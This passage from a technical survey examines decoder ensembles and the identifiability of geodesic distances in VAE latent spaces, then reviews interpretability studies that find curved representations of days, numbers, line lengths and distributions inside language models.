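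The first version, which Tennenholtz and Mannor posted in February 2021, used a single decoder with a predicted variance instead of an ensemble. It did surprisingly badly on data from agents that act at random. On Halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 116, compared with 4,114 for MOPO, an earlier method whose penalty comes from an ensemble of prediction models. Tennenholtz and Mannor suspected that errors in the latent model add up along the geodesic. They suggested trying an ensemble of decoders, although they wrote in an appendix that this would take too much computation for large models. They also tried the radial basis function variance on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the three scores changed from 685, 1,676 and 574 to 613, 1,700 and 498. They did not consider this a significant improvement. A workshop version from the same year, Tennenholtz, Baram and Mannor's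 *Latent Geodesics of Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also mentions ensembles but uses a single decoder.

The revision of October 2022 has $M$ decoders, which Tennenholtz and Mannor train by bootstrapping, a technique that normally gives each model its own random resample of the data. Decoder $i$ outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. When the dynamics are deterministic, the expected metric is

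$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(J_{\mu_i}^\top J_{\mu_i} + J_{\sigma_i}^\top J_{\sigma_i}\right).$$

The first term in the bracket, averaged over the decoders, is the expected metric that Syrota and colleagues use. The second term adds each decoder's own noise estimate. The novelty claim is therefore too broad, and the 2024 paper does not cite the earlier work.

Tennenholtz and Mannor wanted a better penalty for an agent, so they compared their method with an ordinary bootstrap ensemble and with straight-line distance in latent space. Neither comparison isolates the effect on the metric of using several decoders instead of one. Syrota and colleagues' paper introduced the training scheme, the modified energy and the test of whether distances stay consistent after retraining.

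### One encoder, many decoders

Syrota and colleagues build an ensemble only for the decoder. Their reason is that the decoder defines the model of the data, and the encoder is merely a device for fitting it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Create one encoder and $S$ decoders, each decoder with its own random starting weights.
2. For each mini-batch (a small random subset of the data), pick one decoder at random.
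3. Take one gradient step on the usual VAE objective, which updates the encoder and the chosen decoder.
4. Repeat until the losses settle.

The encoder receives an update at every training step, but each of the $S$ decoders receives one at only about one step in $S$. With ten decoders, a run of 100,000 steps updates each decoder only about 10,000 times, so the run must be longer to train each one as fully as a single decoder.

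Training $S$ complete VAEs separately would not give a usable measure of disagreement. Suppose two VAEs learn the same circle of radius 1, but their latent coordinates differ by a quarter-turn. At every $z$, the two decoders output points 1.41 apart, which looks like severe uncertainty even though the two circles are identical. The average of the two decoders traces a circle of radius 0.71, where there are no data.

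A shared encoder prevents this by making every decoder learn the same correspondence between codes and images. The encoder assigns each image $x$ to a small region of latent space, and whichever decoder is selected must reconstruct $x$ from a point in that region. The decoders can still differ between the codes, where nothing constrains them to agree.

Because the decoders in the ensemble share an encoder, they all use the same latent coordinates. Their disagreement therefore does not measure uncertainty about those coordinates or about which features of the data the latent space encodes. The decoders are also not independent, because training each one affects the encoder they share.

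To measure disagreement at a point $z$, Syrota and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of the decoder outputs for each of the $n$ pixels, and average the standard deviations:

$$\mu_i(z) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_{s,i}(z), \qquad \sigma_i(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(f_{s,i}(z) - \mu_i(z)\right)^2}, \qquad u(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(z).$$

If two decoders predict 1 and 4 for an entry, the mean is 2.5 and $\sigma_i$ is 1.5. In a two-dimensional latent space for three classes of handwritten digits, $u$ generally grew with distance from the codes of the training images.

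Dividing by $S$ instead of $S-1$ multiplies the expected variance estimate by $(S-1)/S$, which makes it 20% too low for five decoders. If the errors are Gaussian and perfectly correlated across pixels, the estimate also has a relative standard error of about 70% with five decoders and about 47% with ten. A map of $u$ therefore shows where decoders disagree more reliably than how much they disagree.

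### Drawing a different decoder at each end of a step

For a curve $\gamma$ with $T$ steps, the discretised energy under the expected metric is an average over the ensemble:

$$E(\gamma) \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\left\lVert f_\theta\!\left(\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{t+1}{T}\right)\right) - f_\theta\!\left(\gamma\!\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)\right)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The same decoder $\theta$ appears at both ends of the step. When Syrota and colleagues minimised this energy, the geodesics followed the data less closely than they had hoped. They suspect that the ensemble understates model uncertainty because all its members train on the same data points.

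For their remedy, they write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the decoded ends of one step, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ across the ensemble and cross-covariance $\Sigma_{12}$. The average squared length of the step is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_2 - x_1\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbb{E}[x_2] - \mathbb{E}[x_1]\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{11} + \Sigma_{22}) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{12}).$$

A decoder that overshoots at one end of a short step usually overshoots at the other end too, so the errors cancel in the difference. The last term accounts for this cancellation. Syrota and colleagues drop that term, which in code means drawing two decoders independently, one for each end of the step. Their first reason is that ensembles are known to perform better when their members' predictions are less correlated. Their second is that in a Gaussian process the covariance between two points decreases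 as the points move apart, so a covariance over a longer step may be spurious.

The second reason becomes weaker as the steps get shorter, because neighbouring outputs of a smooth decoder vary together. The expected metric relies on this correlation to turn differences in value into differences in slope. Without the cross-covariance, the weight given to uncertainty depends on how many steps the program uses. The following calculation, which is not in Syrota and colleagues' paper, shows how strong this dependence is.

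As an example, two decoders map a path to parallel straight lines of length 10 that are 0.2 apart. Each line is 0.1 from their average, so the variance is 0.01 everywhere. The lines have equal slopes, so the expected metric adds nothing for uncertainty. If decoders are drawn independently for the two ends of each step, on average half of the steps cross from one line to the other. Each crossing adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the step's squared length, which averages 0.02 per step.

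| Steps | Length of each step | Energy from distance | Energy from disagreement | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

Both rows use the same path and decoders. For a path of length $L$ and variance $v$, divided into $T$ steps, the energy is $L^2/T + 2Tv$. Multiplying by $T$ to make energies comparable across step counts gives $L^2 + 2T^2v$. The first term behaves like an ordinary energy, and the second like a penalty for passing through uncertain regions, with a weight set by the number of steps. Because the second term grows without limit as the steps get finer, the procedure does not approximate any metric on the latent space. The paper does not report the number of steps or decoders.

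The penalty can also distort a curve in the opposite direction from the one intended. Suppose that a path of length 10 with 100 steps crosses a gap of length 2, where the variance is 0.5, and that the variance is zero elsewhere. With even spacing, 19 points fall inside the gap. Each belongs to two steps and so adds 1 to the energy, and the squared step lengths add 1 more, for a total of 20. If the curve crosses the gap in a single step, that step adds 4 and the rest of the path adds about 0.65. Since the program computes the variance only at the points it decodes, a flexible curve can reduce its energy by crossing a gap in long steps instead of going around it. Syrota and colleagues use cubic splines, which probably limit this effect, since a spline with few coefficients cannot change speed so abruptly.

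Differences in the decoders' output values may still be worth counting. In a decoder with tanh units, most slopes shrink towards zero far from the data because the units saturate. Paths there then have almost no length under the expected metric, even if the decoders' outputs are far apart, whereas comparing two independently drawn decoders captures the difference. Adding the variance along the path could keep this benefit and remove the dependence on step count, if the researcher set the variance's weight explicitly rather than leaving it to depend on the discretisation.

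### Distances across 30 retrainings

Syrota and colleagues tested whether their distances stay consistent when the model is retrained. They used MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and FMNIST (images of clothing in the same format). The baseline was a VAE with the radial basis function variance, using ten Gaussian bumps in latent space. They trained each method with 30 random seeds and computed geodesic distances between the same 100 pairs of test images each time. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, has no units, so it can be compared across methods whose distances are on different scales.

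A paired $t$-test then compared the two methods' coefficients over the 100 pairs. A negative $t$ means that the ensemble's distances varied less.

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | −16.8 |
| MNIST, all digits | 2 | −16.3 |
| FMNIST | 2 | −15.3 |
| MNIST, all digits | 50 | −6.5 |

The test takes the claim the researchers favour, that the ensemble has the lower variation, as its null hypothesis, whereas a test would normally try to reject the opposite claim. The reported $p$-values, which range from 0.999 to 1.000, therefore show only that the data give no reason to reject the favoured claim. The $t$-values can be used for the usual test as well, and with 100 pairs even −6.5 corresponds to a $p$-value far below 0.001, so the conclusion stands although the reported $p$-values do not support it.

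Dividing $t$ by the square root of 100, the number of pairs, gives a rough effect size. The ensemble's average advantage was about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations of the pairwise differences with two latent dimensions, and 0.65 with fifty. The ensemble therefore still had an advantage with fifty dimensions, where heuristics are supposed to fail, but a less consistent one. The evidence is also somewhat weaker than the $t$-values suggest, because the test treats the pairs as independent. All 100 pairs come from the same 30 trained models, so one odd training run can shift many pairs at once.

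A low coefficient of variation means that a method's results are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If the true distance is 10, a method that returns 6.0 ± 0.1 has a coefficient of 1.7%, while one that returns 10 ± 1 has a coefficient of 10%. The first method looks six times as reliable, even though its estimates are always far too low. Syrota and colleagues do not report a test of accuracy, although Hauberg's circle data, whose geodesics are known, would have allowed one.

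Two features of the ensemble could lower its variation for reasons unrelated to geometry. First, an average over several decoders varies less between training runs than the baseline's single mean decoder. Comparing the ensemble with its own mean decoder, without any uncertainty term, would separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of modelling where the data end. Second, the modified energy may contribute. If one also measures lengths with a different decoder at each end of a step, the 100-step path in the example above has a length of 16.2 instead of 10. If the distance has a standard deviation of 1 across retrainings and the surplus stays the same, the coefficient of variation falls from 10% to 6.2%, although the distance is no more certain.

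### Limits of ensemble diversity

An ensemble can reveal uncertainty only where training has produced differences between its members. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), which applies ensembles to models of fluid flow, describes keeping the members functionally diverse as the method's main difficulty and cites a simple example in which the diversity collapses. For latent manifolds, the concern is a hole in the data, like the one that an ordinary feed-forward decoder filled smoothly in Hauberg's circle experiment. If all members share an architecture that fills holes in the same way, they will agree inside the hole, and their agreement will look the same as agreement supported by data.

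Supporters of ensembles can reply that different starts lead to different solutions, as *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* argues, and that $u$ did rise away from the digit codes. But the poor fit of Syrota and colleagues' first geodesics to the data suggests that the natural spread among the decoders was too small in this application. Their remedy gives more weight to existing disagreement, so it does not help where the decoders agree by accident.

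Bootstrapping addresses the cause that Syrota and colleagues suspect, because it trains each decoder on a different resample containing about 63% of the distinct data points. It mainly adds disagreement where data are sparse, and helps least in a hole in the data, where every resample is empty. Syrota and colleagues also mention that bootstrap methods have shown similar problems. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* points to a modified ensemble by Pearce and colleagues that gives approximate posterior samples. This method draws a random set of weights from the prior for each member and penalises the member for moving away from them. Members can then still extrapolate differently where data are absent, and the researcher sets the spread by choosing the prior.

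The training time and memory an ensemble needs grow in proportion to its number of members, but this is a weaker objection for small decoders than for large networks. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes this growth but still describes ensembles as the empirical state of the art for large models on which full Bayesian sampling is not feasible.

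A Laplace approximation needs only one training run. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights and uses the curvature of the loss to set its width, giving a large variance to weights the data barely constrain. Decoders drawn from this Gaussian share an encoder, which solves the alignment problem without a special training scheme. However, the curvature matrix is so large that practitioners keep only parts of it. A last layer that connects 256 hidden units to the 4,096 entries of an activation vector has about a million weights, so the full matrix for that layer has about a trillion entries. The Gaussian also describes a single region of good fit and misses the other solutions that random starts can find. Syrota and colleagues compared their ensemble only with the radial basis function network, so it remains open whether a Laplace approximation would give distances that are as stable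 under retraining.

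## What survives retraining, 2025

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the data distribution equally well. If it is not identifiable, no amount of data can determine its value. In 2025, Syrota and colleagues followed the work on ensembles with *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, which proves that geodesic distances under the pullback metric are identifiable, given four assumptions. Latent coordinates and the straight-line distances between them are generally not identifiable.

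### One curve, two sets of coordinates

Suppose a model has one latent coordinate $z$, spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a decoder that traces a half-circle of radius 3:

$$f_a(z) = \big(3\cos\pi(z-1),\; 3\sin\pi(z-1)\big).$$

A second model uses the coordinate $w = z^2$, which runs from 1 to 4, and the decoder $f_b(w) = f_a(\sqrt{w})$. It produces the same points with the same probabilities as the first, so the two models fit every dataset equally well.

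The start, top and end of the half-circle have codes 1, 1.5 and 2 in the first model, and 1, 2.25 and 4 in the second. The top's code is therefore 0.5 from each end's code in the first model, but 1.25 from the start's and 1.75 from the end's in the second, so even the ratio of the two distances differs. The top is 4.71 from each end in both models when distance is measured along the decoded curve.

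This example changes both the decoder and the distribution of the latent coordinate. A standard VAE rules it out by fixing that distribution as a Gaussian, but with two or more coordinates it still allows rotations and Hauberg's swirl. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) shows that, in general, a change of coordinates is undetectable from the data only if it turns one permitted latent distribution into another and one permitted decoder into another. Probabilistic PCA permits only linear decoders and one Gaussian latent distribution, which leaves rotations and reflections. A flexible neural network permits so many decoders that the decoder condition excludes very little.

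### The assumptions and the proof

The theorem applies to smooth decoders under four assumptions:

1. The latent space is compact (closed and bounded).
2. The decoder is injective, so no two codes decode to the same point.
3. The decoder's Jacobian has full column rank, so every small step in latent space moves the decoded point.
4. All decoders in the model class have the same image, meaning that they trace the same surface.

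Syrota and colleagues regard the first assumption as a technicality, and the finite range of floating-point numbers already satisfies it. A VAE that has stopped using a latent coordinate violates the third. The fourth is implausible for a flexible network if read literally, but the proof only compares two decoders that produce the same data distribution. Two such decoders trace the same surface anyway if the latent distribution gives some probability to every region of the latent space.

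The theorem also assumes a fixed noise level. With one latent coordinate and one output, the decoder $0.6z$ with noise of standard deviation 0.8 and the decoder $0.8z$ with noise of standard deviation 0.6 both produce a standard Gaussian, but a unit step in $z$ has length 0.6 under the first and 0.8 under the second. In the VAE loss for activation vectors, the weight $\beta$ acts as the noise level, so the theorem applies only to retrainings that use the same $\beta$.

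The first three assumptions make each decoder a smooth, invertible map onto its surface. One can therefore decode a code $z$ with the first decoder and convert the result back into a code with the inverse of the second:

$$A(z) = f_b^{-1}(f_a(z)), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z).$$

The two models therefore differ only by the change of latent coordinates $A$, which leaves the pullback length of every small step unchanged. Curve lengths, geodesic distances, angles and volumes follow from the lengths of small steps, so they agree too. The two decoders are two charts of one manifold, much as two map projections of a country give its towns different coordinates without changing the lengths of the roads between them. An earlier result by Xi and Bloem-Reddy completes the proof by showing that every unnoticed change of coordinates has the form of $A$.

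The theorem does not cover statements about a particular coordinate, such as "the first latent coordinate measures formality". Averages also need care. The usual average on a manifold is a point that minimizes the mean squared geodesic distance to the data. The set of such points is identifiable, but it can contain more than one. For example, two opposite points on a circle have two midpoints.

An identifiable distance is not necessarily useful. Syrota and colleagues point out that a distance of 0 between identical codes and 1 between all others is identifiable. The chord between two decoded points is also identifiable, and computing it needs no optimisation. Geodesics are therefore preferable to chords only if they describe the data better.

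### When straight-line distances survive

In a companion result, Syrota and colleagues show that Euclidean distance in latent space can agree with the pullback metric, up to a constant factor, only if $G$ is the same everywhere, which means the surface has zero curvature. If the two distances are exactly equal, the only remaining changes of coordinates are translations, rotations and reflections. They conclude that one has to choose between flat decoders, which need little computation, and curved ones, which need a lot.

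"Curvature" here means intrinsic curvature, which depends only on distances measured along the surface. A rolled-up sheet of paper has none, and neither does any curve. A decoder that is flat in this sense can still trace a strongly bent curve in activation space, such as the half-circle.

The conclusion is also too strong, because the proof assumes that the latent distance must match the pullback distance. A latent distance can be identifiable without matching it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe a VAE trained on data from several labelled environments, with a fixed latent distribution for each. Under their conditions the codes are unique, so the distances between them are too, even if the decoder is curved. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) gives an example for binary data without labels. Each output is a fixed function of a weighted sum of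 the latent coordinates, and the decoder becomes unique up to a rotation as the number of outputs grows. Rotations preserve straight-line distances, so these become identifiable even though the surface is curved. It curves because the outputs are probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Identifiable straight-line distances therefore require labels or a restricted decoder, and flatness is only one possible restriction.

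A decoder that is only approximately rigid gives approximate stability. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, bound how far the codes of two retrainings can differ after the best rotation, reflection and shift:

$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2}.$$

Here $1+L$ bounds the factor by which the decoder locally stretches or shrinks distances, and $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The square root is 0.14 for $L = 0.01$ and 0.46 for $L = 0.1$, so even mild distortion weakens the guarantee considerably. The guarantee only sets an upper limit on disagreement, so actual retrainings may agree much better.

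### Thirty retrainings of two models

To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained two models, each with an ensemble of eight decoders. They trained each model from 30 random seeds and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of test images every time. As in the 2024 test, they computed a coefficient of variation for each pair, but this time they compared geodesic distances with straight-line latent distances. A negative $t$ means the geodesic distances varied less.

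| Dataset | Model | Latent dimensions | Injective decoder | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | VAE with a flow-based decoder | 2 | yes | −8.64 |
| CelebA, photographs of faces | convolutional VAE | 64 | not guaranteed | −22.33 |

The flow-based decoder is invertible by construction, so this model satisfies all four assumptions. For the CelebA model, Syrota and colleagues checked after training that the Jacobian had full rank. They again used the claim they favoured as the null hypothesis, so the reported $p$-values of 1.00 are uninformative, but the $t$-values are large enough to support the conclusion anyway. They show the coefficients only as histograms.

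The model with the larger $t$ may violate the injectivity assumption, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in overall scale between runs could be part of it. If every straight-line distance between codes is 20% longer in one run, the test counts this as variation even though the relative distances are unchanged. Geodesic lengths do not have this problem, because the decoded images have to match the pixel values of the data. Dividing each run's distances by their average would show how much of the advantage remains.

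As in 2024, low variation is not evidence of accuracy. The straight-line distance between two test images would have scored best in this comparison, with a coefficient of variation of exactly zero, because the images never change. On CelebA, the images along geodesics and along straight latent lines looked almost the same. The experiment also used the modified energy from 2024, whereas the theorem concerns the pullback metric of a single decoder.

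Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, tested the assumption that retrained models trace nearly the same surface. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), then measured the decoded length of a straight latent line from each test image to each of a few reference images. Using only these lengths, they matched 10,000 test images between the two networks almost perfectly. In a separate check on 100 images, straight lines ranked pairs by energy almost exactly as true geodesics did, with rank correlations of 0.99 on MNIST and 1.00 on CIFAR-10.

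A curved change of coordinates would turn a straight latent line into a different path, so the good matches suggest that these retrainings differed only mildly. The matches are weaker evidence about geodesics, because both networks reconstruct the images, and chords between the reconstructions would probably have matched them too.

### Decoders that overlap and fits that nearly agree

Syrota and colleagues name injectivity as the one assumption that causes real difficulty, since an ordinary VAE does not guarantee it. If a decoder winds twice around a circle of radius 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to $4\pi$, two points a quarter-turn apart can have the codes 0 and $\pi/2$, at a distance of 1.57, or 0 and $5\pi/2$, at a distance of 7.85. The distance a researcher finds depends on the encoder, even though the decoded points are the same.

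The theorem also assumes that the two fitted distributions are exactly equal. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that identifiability is an asymptotic property, so finite data cannot guarantee it. Nearly equal fits can give very different distances. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. An injective decoder with one latent coordinate cannot close the circle, so it leaves a gap. If one model leaves a tiny gap between Sunday and Monday, the path between those days goes the long way round and has length 5.39. If another model leaves the gap between Wednesday and Thursday, the path between Sunday and Monday has length 0.90. Both models reconstruct all seven days, and their curves differ only where there are no data. A second latent coordinate would allow a closed ring, but the decoder would then also have to fill the hole in the middle.

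Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in the networks themselves. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, they studied models that score each answer by an inner product, including language models and image classifiers. They constructed pairs of models whose output distributions become arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear map relates their internal representations. Each model in a pair is nearly certain of its first choice, so rearranging the representations of the different answers hardly changes any probability. They found a similar effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations. These results don't cover VAEs, but they show that a guarantee for exactly equal distributions need not hold approximately for nearly equal ones.

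### Arbitrary coordinates and missing data

Non-identifiability and epistemic uncertainty both make retrained models disagree, but only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. An ensemble whose members share an encoder gives only one straight-line distance between two prompts, so it shows no uncertainty about that distance. Training a new encoder can still change the distance, however much data there is.

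Conversely, the length of a geodesic that crosses a gap in the data is identifiable, but estimates from eight decoders might range from 4 to 9. Data from inside the gap would narrow that range. If the theorem's assumptions hold, variation in geodesic distances across full retrainings comes from limited data or imperfect training. Variation in straight-line distances also comes from the arbitrary choice of coordinates. The distortion ratio of Raval and colleagues divides a geodesic distance by a straight-line latent distance, so its denominator is generally not identifiable.

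Agreement between runs also does not show that a distance corresponds to anything outside the model. Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" for agreement between runs and "structural identifiability" for recovery of a real factor behind the data. The theorem on geodesic distances establishes only statistical identifiability.

### Choosing a distance in the data space

Every pullback metric starts from a distance in the data space, and the theorem holds for any smooth choice. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly affects the results, but say that most data have units that suggest a suitable one. That is reasonable for lengths or concentrations, but the entries of an activation vector have no units.

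A half-circle is 1.57 times as long as the chord between its ends. Counting differences perpendicular to the chord three times as heavily raises this ratio to 3.34, and counting them a tenth as heavily lowers it to 1.02. All three ratios are identifiable and describe the same data.

The choice also matters in practice. Yu and colleagues matched images between different pretrained vision networks, scoring a perfect match as 1. On CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance between classifier scores gave 0.047, while a spherical distance from a decoder trained to tell individual images apart gave 0.387. When they reused one network's classifier on another network's representations, the Euclidean version was more accurate, at 0.955 against 0.915. The better version therefore depended on the task, though the two differ in their decoders as well as their distances.

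*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) partly defends Euclidean distance for language models. It argues that gradient descent can favour a Euclidean structure in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular, even though the training objective does not require one. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Under the Euclidean inner product, the angles between the representations of 128 Wikidata entities consistently deviated from 90 degrees, and an alternative inner product brought them close to 90. This favours the alternative only if unrelated entities ought to be perpendicular. Another option is to measure a step by its effect on the network's output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats this as one of three possible geometries for activation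 space.

The theorem of Syrota and colleagues applies to refitting the VAE to the same activation vectors, not to retraining the language model. If the language model is retrained and reaches exactly the same next-token probabilities, its final-layer representations can still differ by an invertible linear map, as Park and colleagues showed. Nielsen and colleagues explain that they can differ in no other way, provided the representations span the whole space. This kind of retraining would therefore not change whether a concept's final-layer representations lie on a straight line, but it might change the ratio of geodesic to chord for a curved concept.

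## Evidence of curved concept structure in language models, 2024 to 2026

A VAE with a flexible decoder can fit a curved surface to almost any data, so the best evidence for curvature comes from experiments that found it without a VAE. Most of these experiments study concepts with a known order, such as days, numbers and dates. Researchers can predict the shape that such a concept should form, move an activation vector to a different position on it, and check whether the model's answer changes as expected.

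### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle through a general search. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Rebuilding a feature with several dimensions tends to take many dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. They grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored each result on whether it could be split into one-dimensional parts. Of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years were all among the 28 ranked hardest to split.

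To test whether a network uses the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle, moved the vector at "Monday" to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's, so the plane carries nearly all the information about the day that later layers use. GPT-2 also has the circles but solves only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems, so a network can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

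The intervention also does not show that the larger models calculate by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They located a subspace that holds the sum at layer 18. Copying the subspace's contents from the prompt "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. Copying in the opposite direction produced the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. A circle for the answer appeared at the last token only around layers 22 to 25. The two studies are compatible if the circles store the months in the question and answer, while the calculation between them uses ordinary numbers.

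### Numbers and line lengths

Numbers themselves have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In GPT-J, a Fourier transform of the activations for 0 to 360 showed strong periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the first principal component for 0 to 99 grew roughly in proportion to the number. They combined the two patterns into a generalised helix:

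$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Linear regression gives the matrix $C$. The numbers 7 and 17 share a position on the circle with period 10, and the linear term and the circle with period 100 help separate them.

For the intervention, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, inserted a fitted vector for the correct number, and measured how much the score (logit) of the correct answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

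| Inserted vector | $a+b$ | $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | $a \times 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation vector | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but does far worse on addition, so the periodic shape matters for addition. On division and multiplication, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests these tasks depend on structure the helix doesn't capture.

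A third example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the count on low-dimensional curves. Within a family of sparse features, each feature responds to a short stretch of these curves, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. The model adds up token lengths to reach a position on the curve, and attention heads then twist the curve.

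Features of this kind are evidence of curvature. Along a straight line, any weighted sum of the coordinates steadily rises, steadily falls or stays constant. A feature that applies a threshold to one such sum therefore cannot respond only to counts in the middle, but on a bent curve it can. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, reports features with these hill-shaped responses to line position.

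### Inferring a normal distribution from examples

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task based on quantities that vary continuously, unlike days and character counts. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Each activation vector thus has two known coordinates, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the model's output shows whether an intervention has changed them.

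Sarfati and colleagues collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with $\sigma = 100$, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with $\mu = 500$. They found two smooth curves in the principal components at layer 14, which they describe as orthogonal and substantially bent. Other Llama models and models from the LFM and OLMo families gave similar results. Adding a displacement along one curve to a displacement along the other did not reproduce the actual activations for that mean and standard deviation, so the full surface is not simply the sum of the two curves.

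The intervention added half the difference between the mean last-layer vectors for $\mu = 700$ and $\mu = 300$ to vectors for 300. This was meant to shift the output mean to 500 while keeping $\sigma$ at 100, but the steered outputs that reached a mean of 500 had a much larger spread. Steering along a spline through the average vectors for intermediate values of $\mu$ kept the outputs much closer to the intended distribution.

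The task does not force this outcome. For a normal distribution, the log-probability of the number $k$ is

$$\ln p(k) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,k - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,k^2 + \text{a term that is the same for every } k.$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, the part that depends on $k$ is linear in $\mu$. The last step of the network is also linear, apart from a normalisation. If we ignore that normalisation, the network could place the means on a straight line, and the point halfway between 300 and 700 would give exactly $\mu = 500$ and $\sigma = 100$. The extra spread is therefore evidence about how this network encodes the distributions.

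Small errors in the tails would be enough to cause it. Suppose the score of an unlikely number never falls more than 4 below the peak, which puts about 3% of the total probability on this floor at either end. Halfway along the straight line, the averaged score then stays between −2 and −2.35 for every number from 200 to 800, so the output is almost flat over that range. Sarfati and colleagues do not test this illustrative calculation, but it shows that a straight-line intervention can fail badly even when the two end distributions are nearly perfect.

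The network also produces wide distributions without any intervention. When the mean of the source numbers switched from 300 to 700, the output mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. The straight-line intervention leaves the set of vectors with $\sigma = 100$, but it may reach states that the network enters when the evidence changes.

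Linear methods can read the mean accurately despite the bend. A linear classifier identified which of the nine means an activation vector came from, with accuracy between 0.87 and 0.99 depending on the layer. Classifiers trained to separate two neighbouring means became less accurate when applied further along the curve, so no single direction tracks the mean over the whole range.

### Dates, cities and stories

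In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared several candidate shapes for the same data. Each candidate specifies how far apart any two labels should be. The researchers fitted a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions to reproduce those distances, and measured the error on held-out examples. Across three small model families, the best fit was a circle for calendar dates, a logarithmic line for durations and a sphere for the world's cities. The scores of different shapes were often close, and identifying a single best shape for each task required repeated resampling.

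The best-fitting shape also depended on the question in the prompt. With the same sentences about birthdays, representations of dates formed a circle when the question was who was oldest and separate clusters when it was who was born in summer.

Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to test whether the model uses these structures. Noise in the two-dimensional subspace of the date circle lowered accuracy, but noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model relies on the subspace, but not that the circular arrangement within it matters, because noise would also destroy the information if the dates lay along a line.

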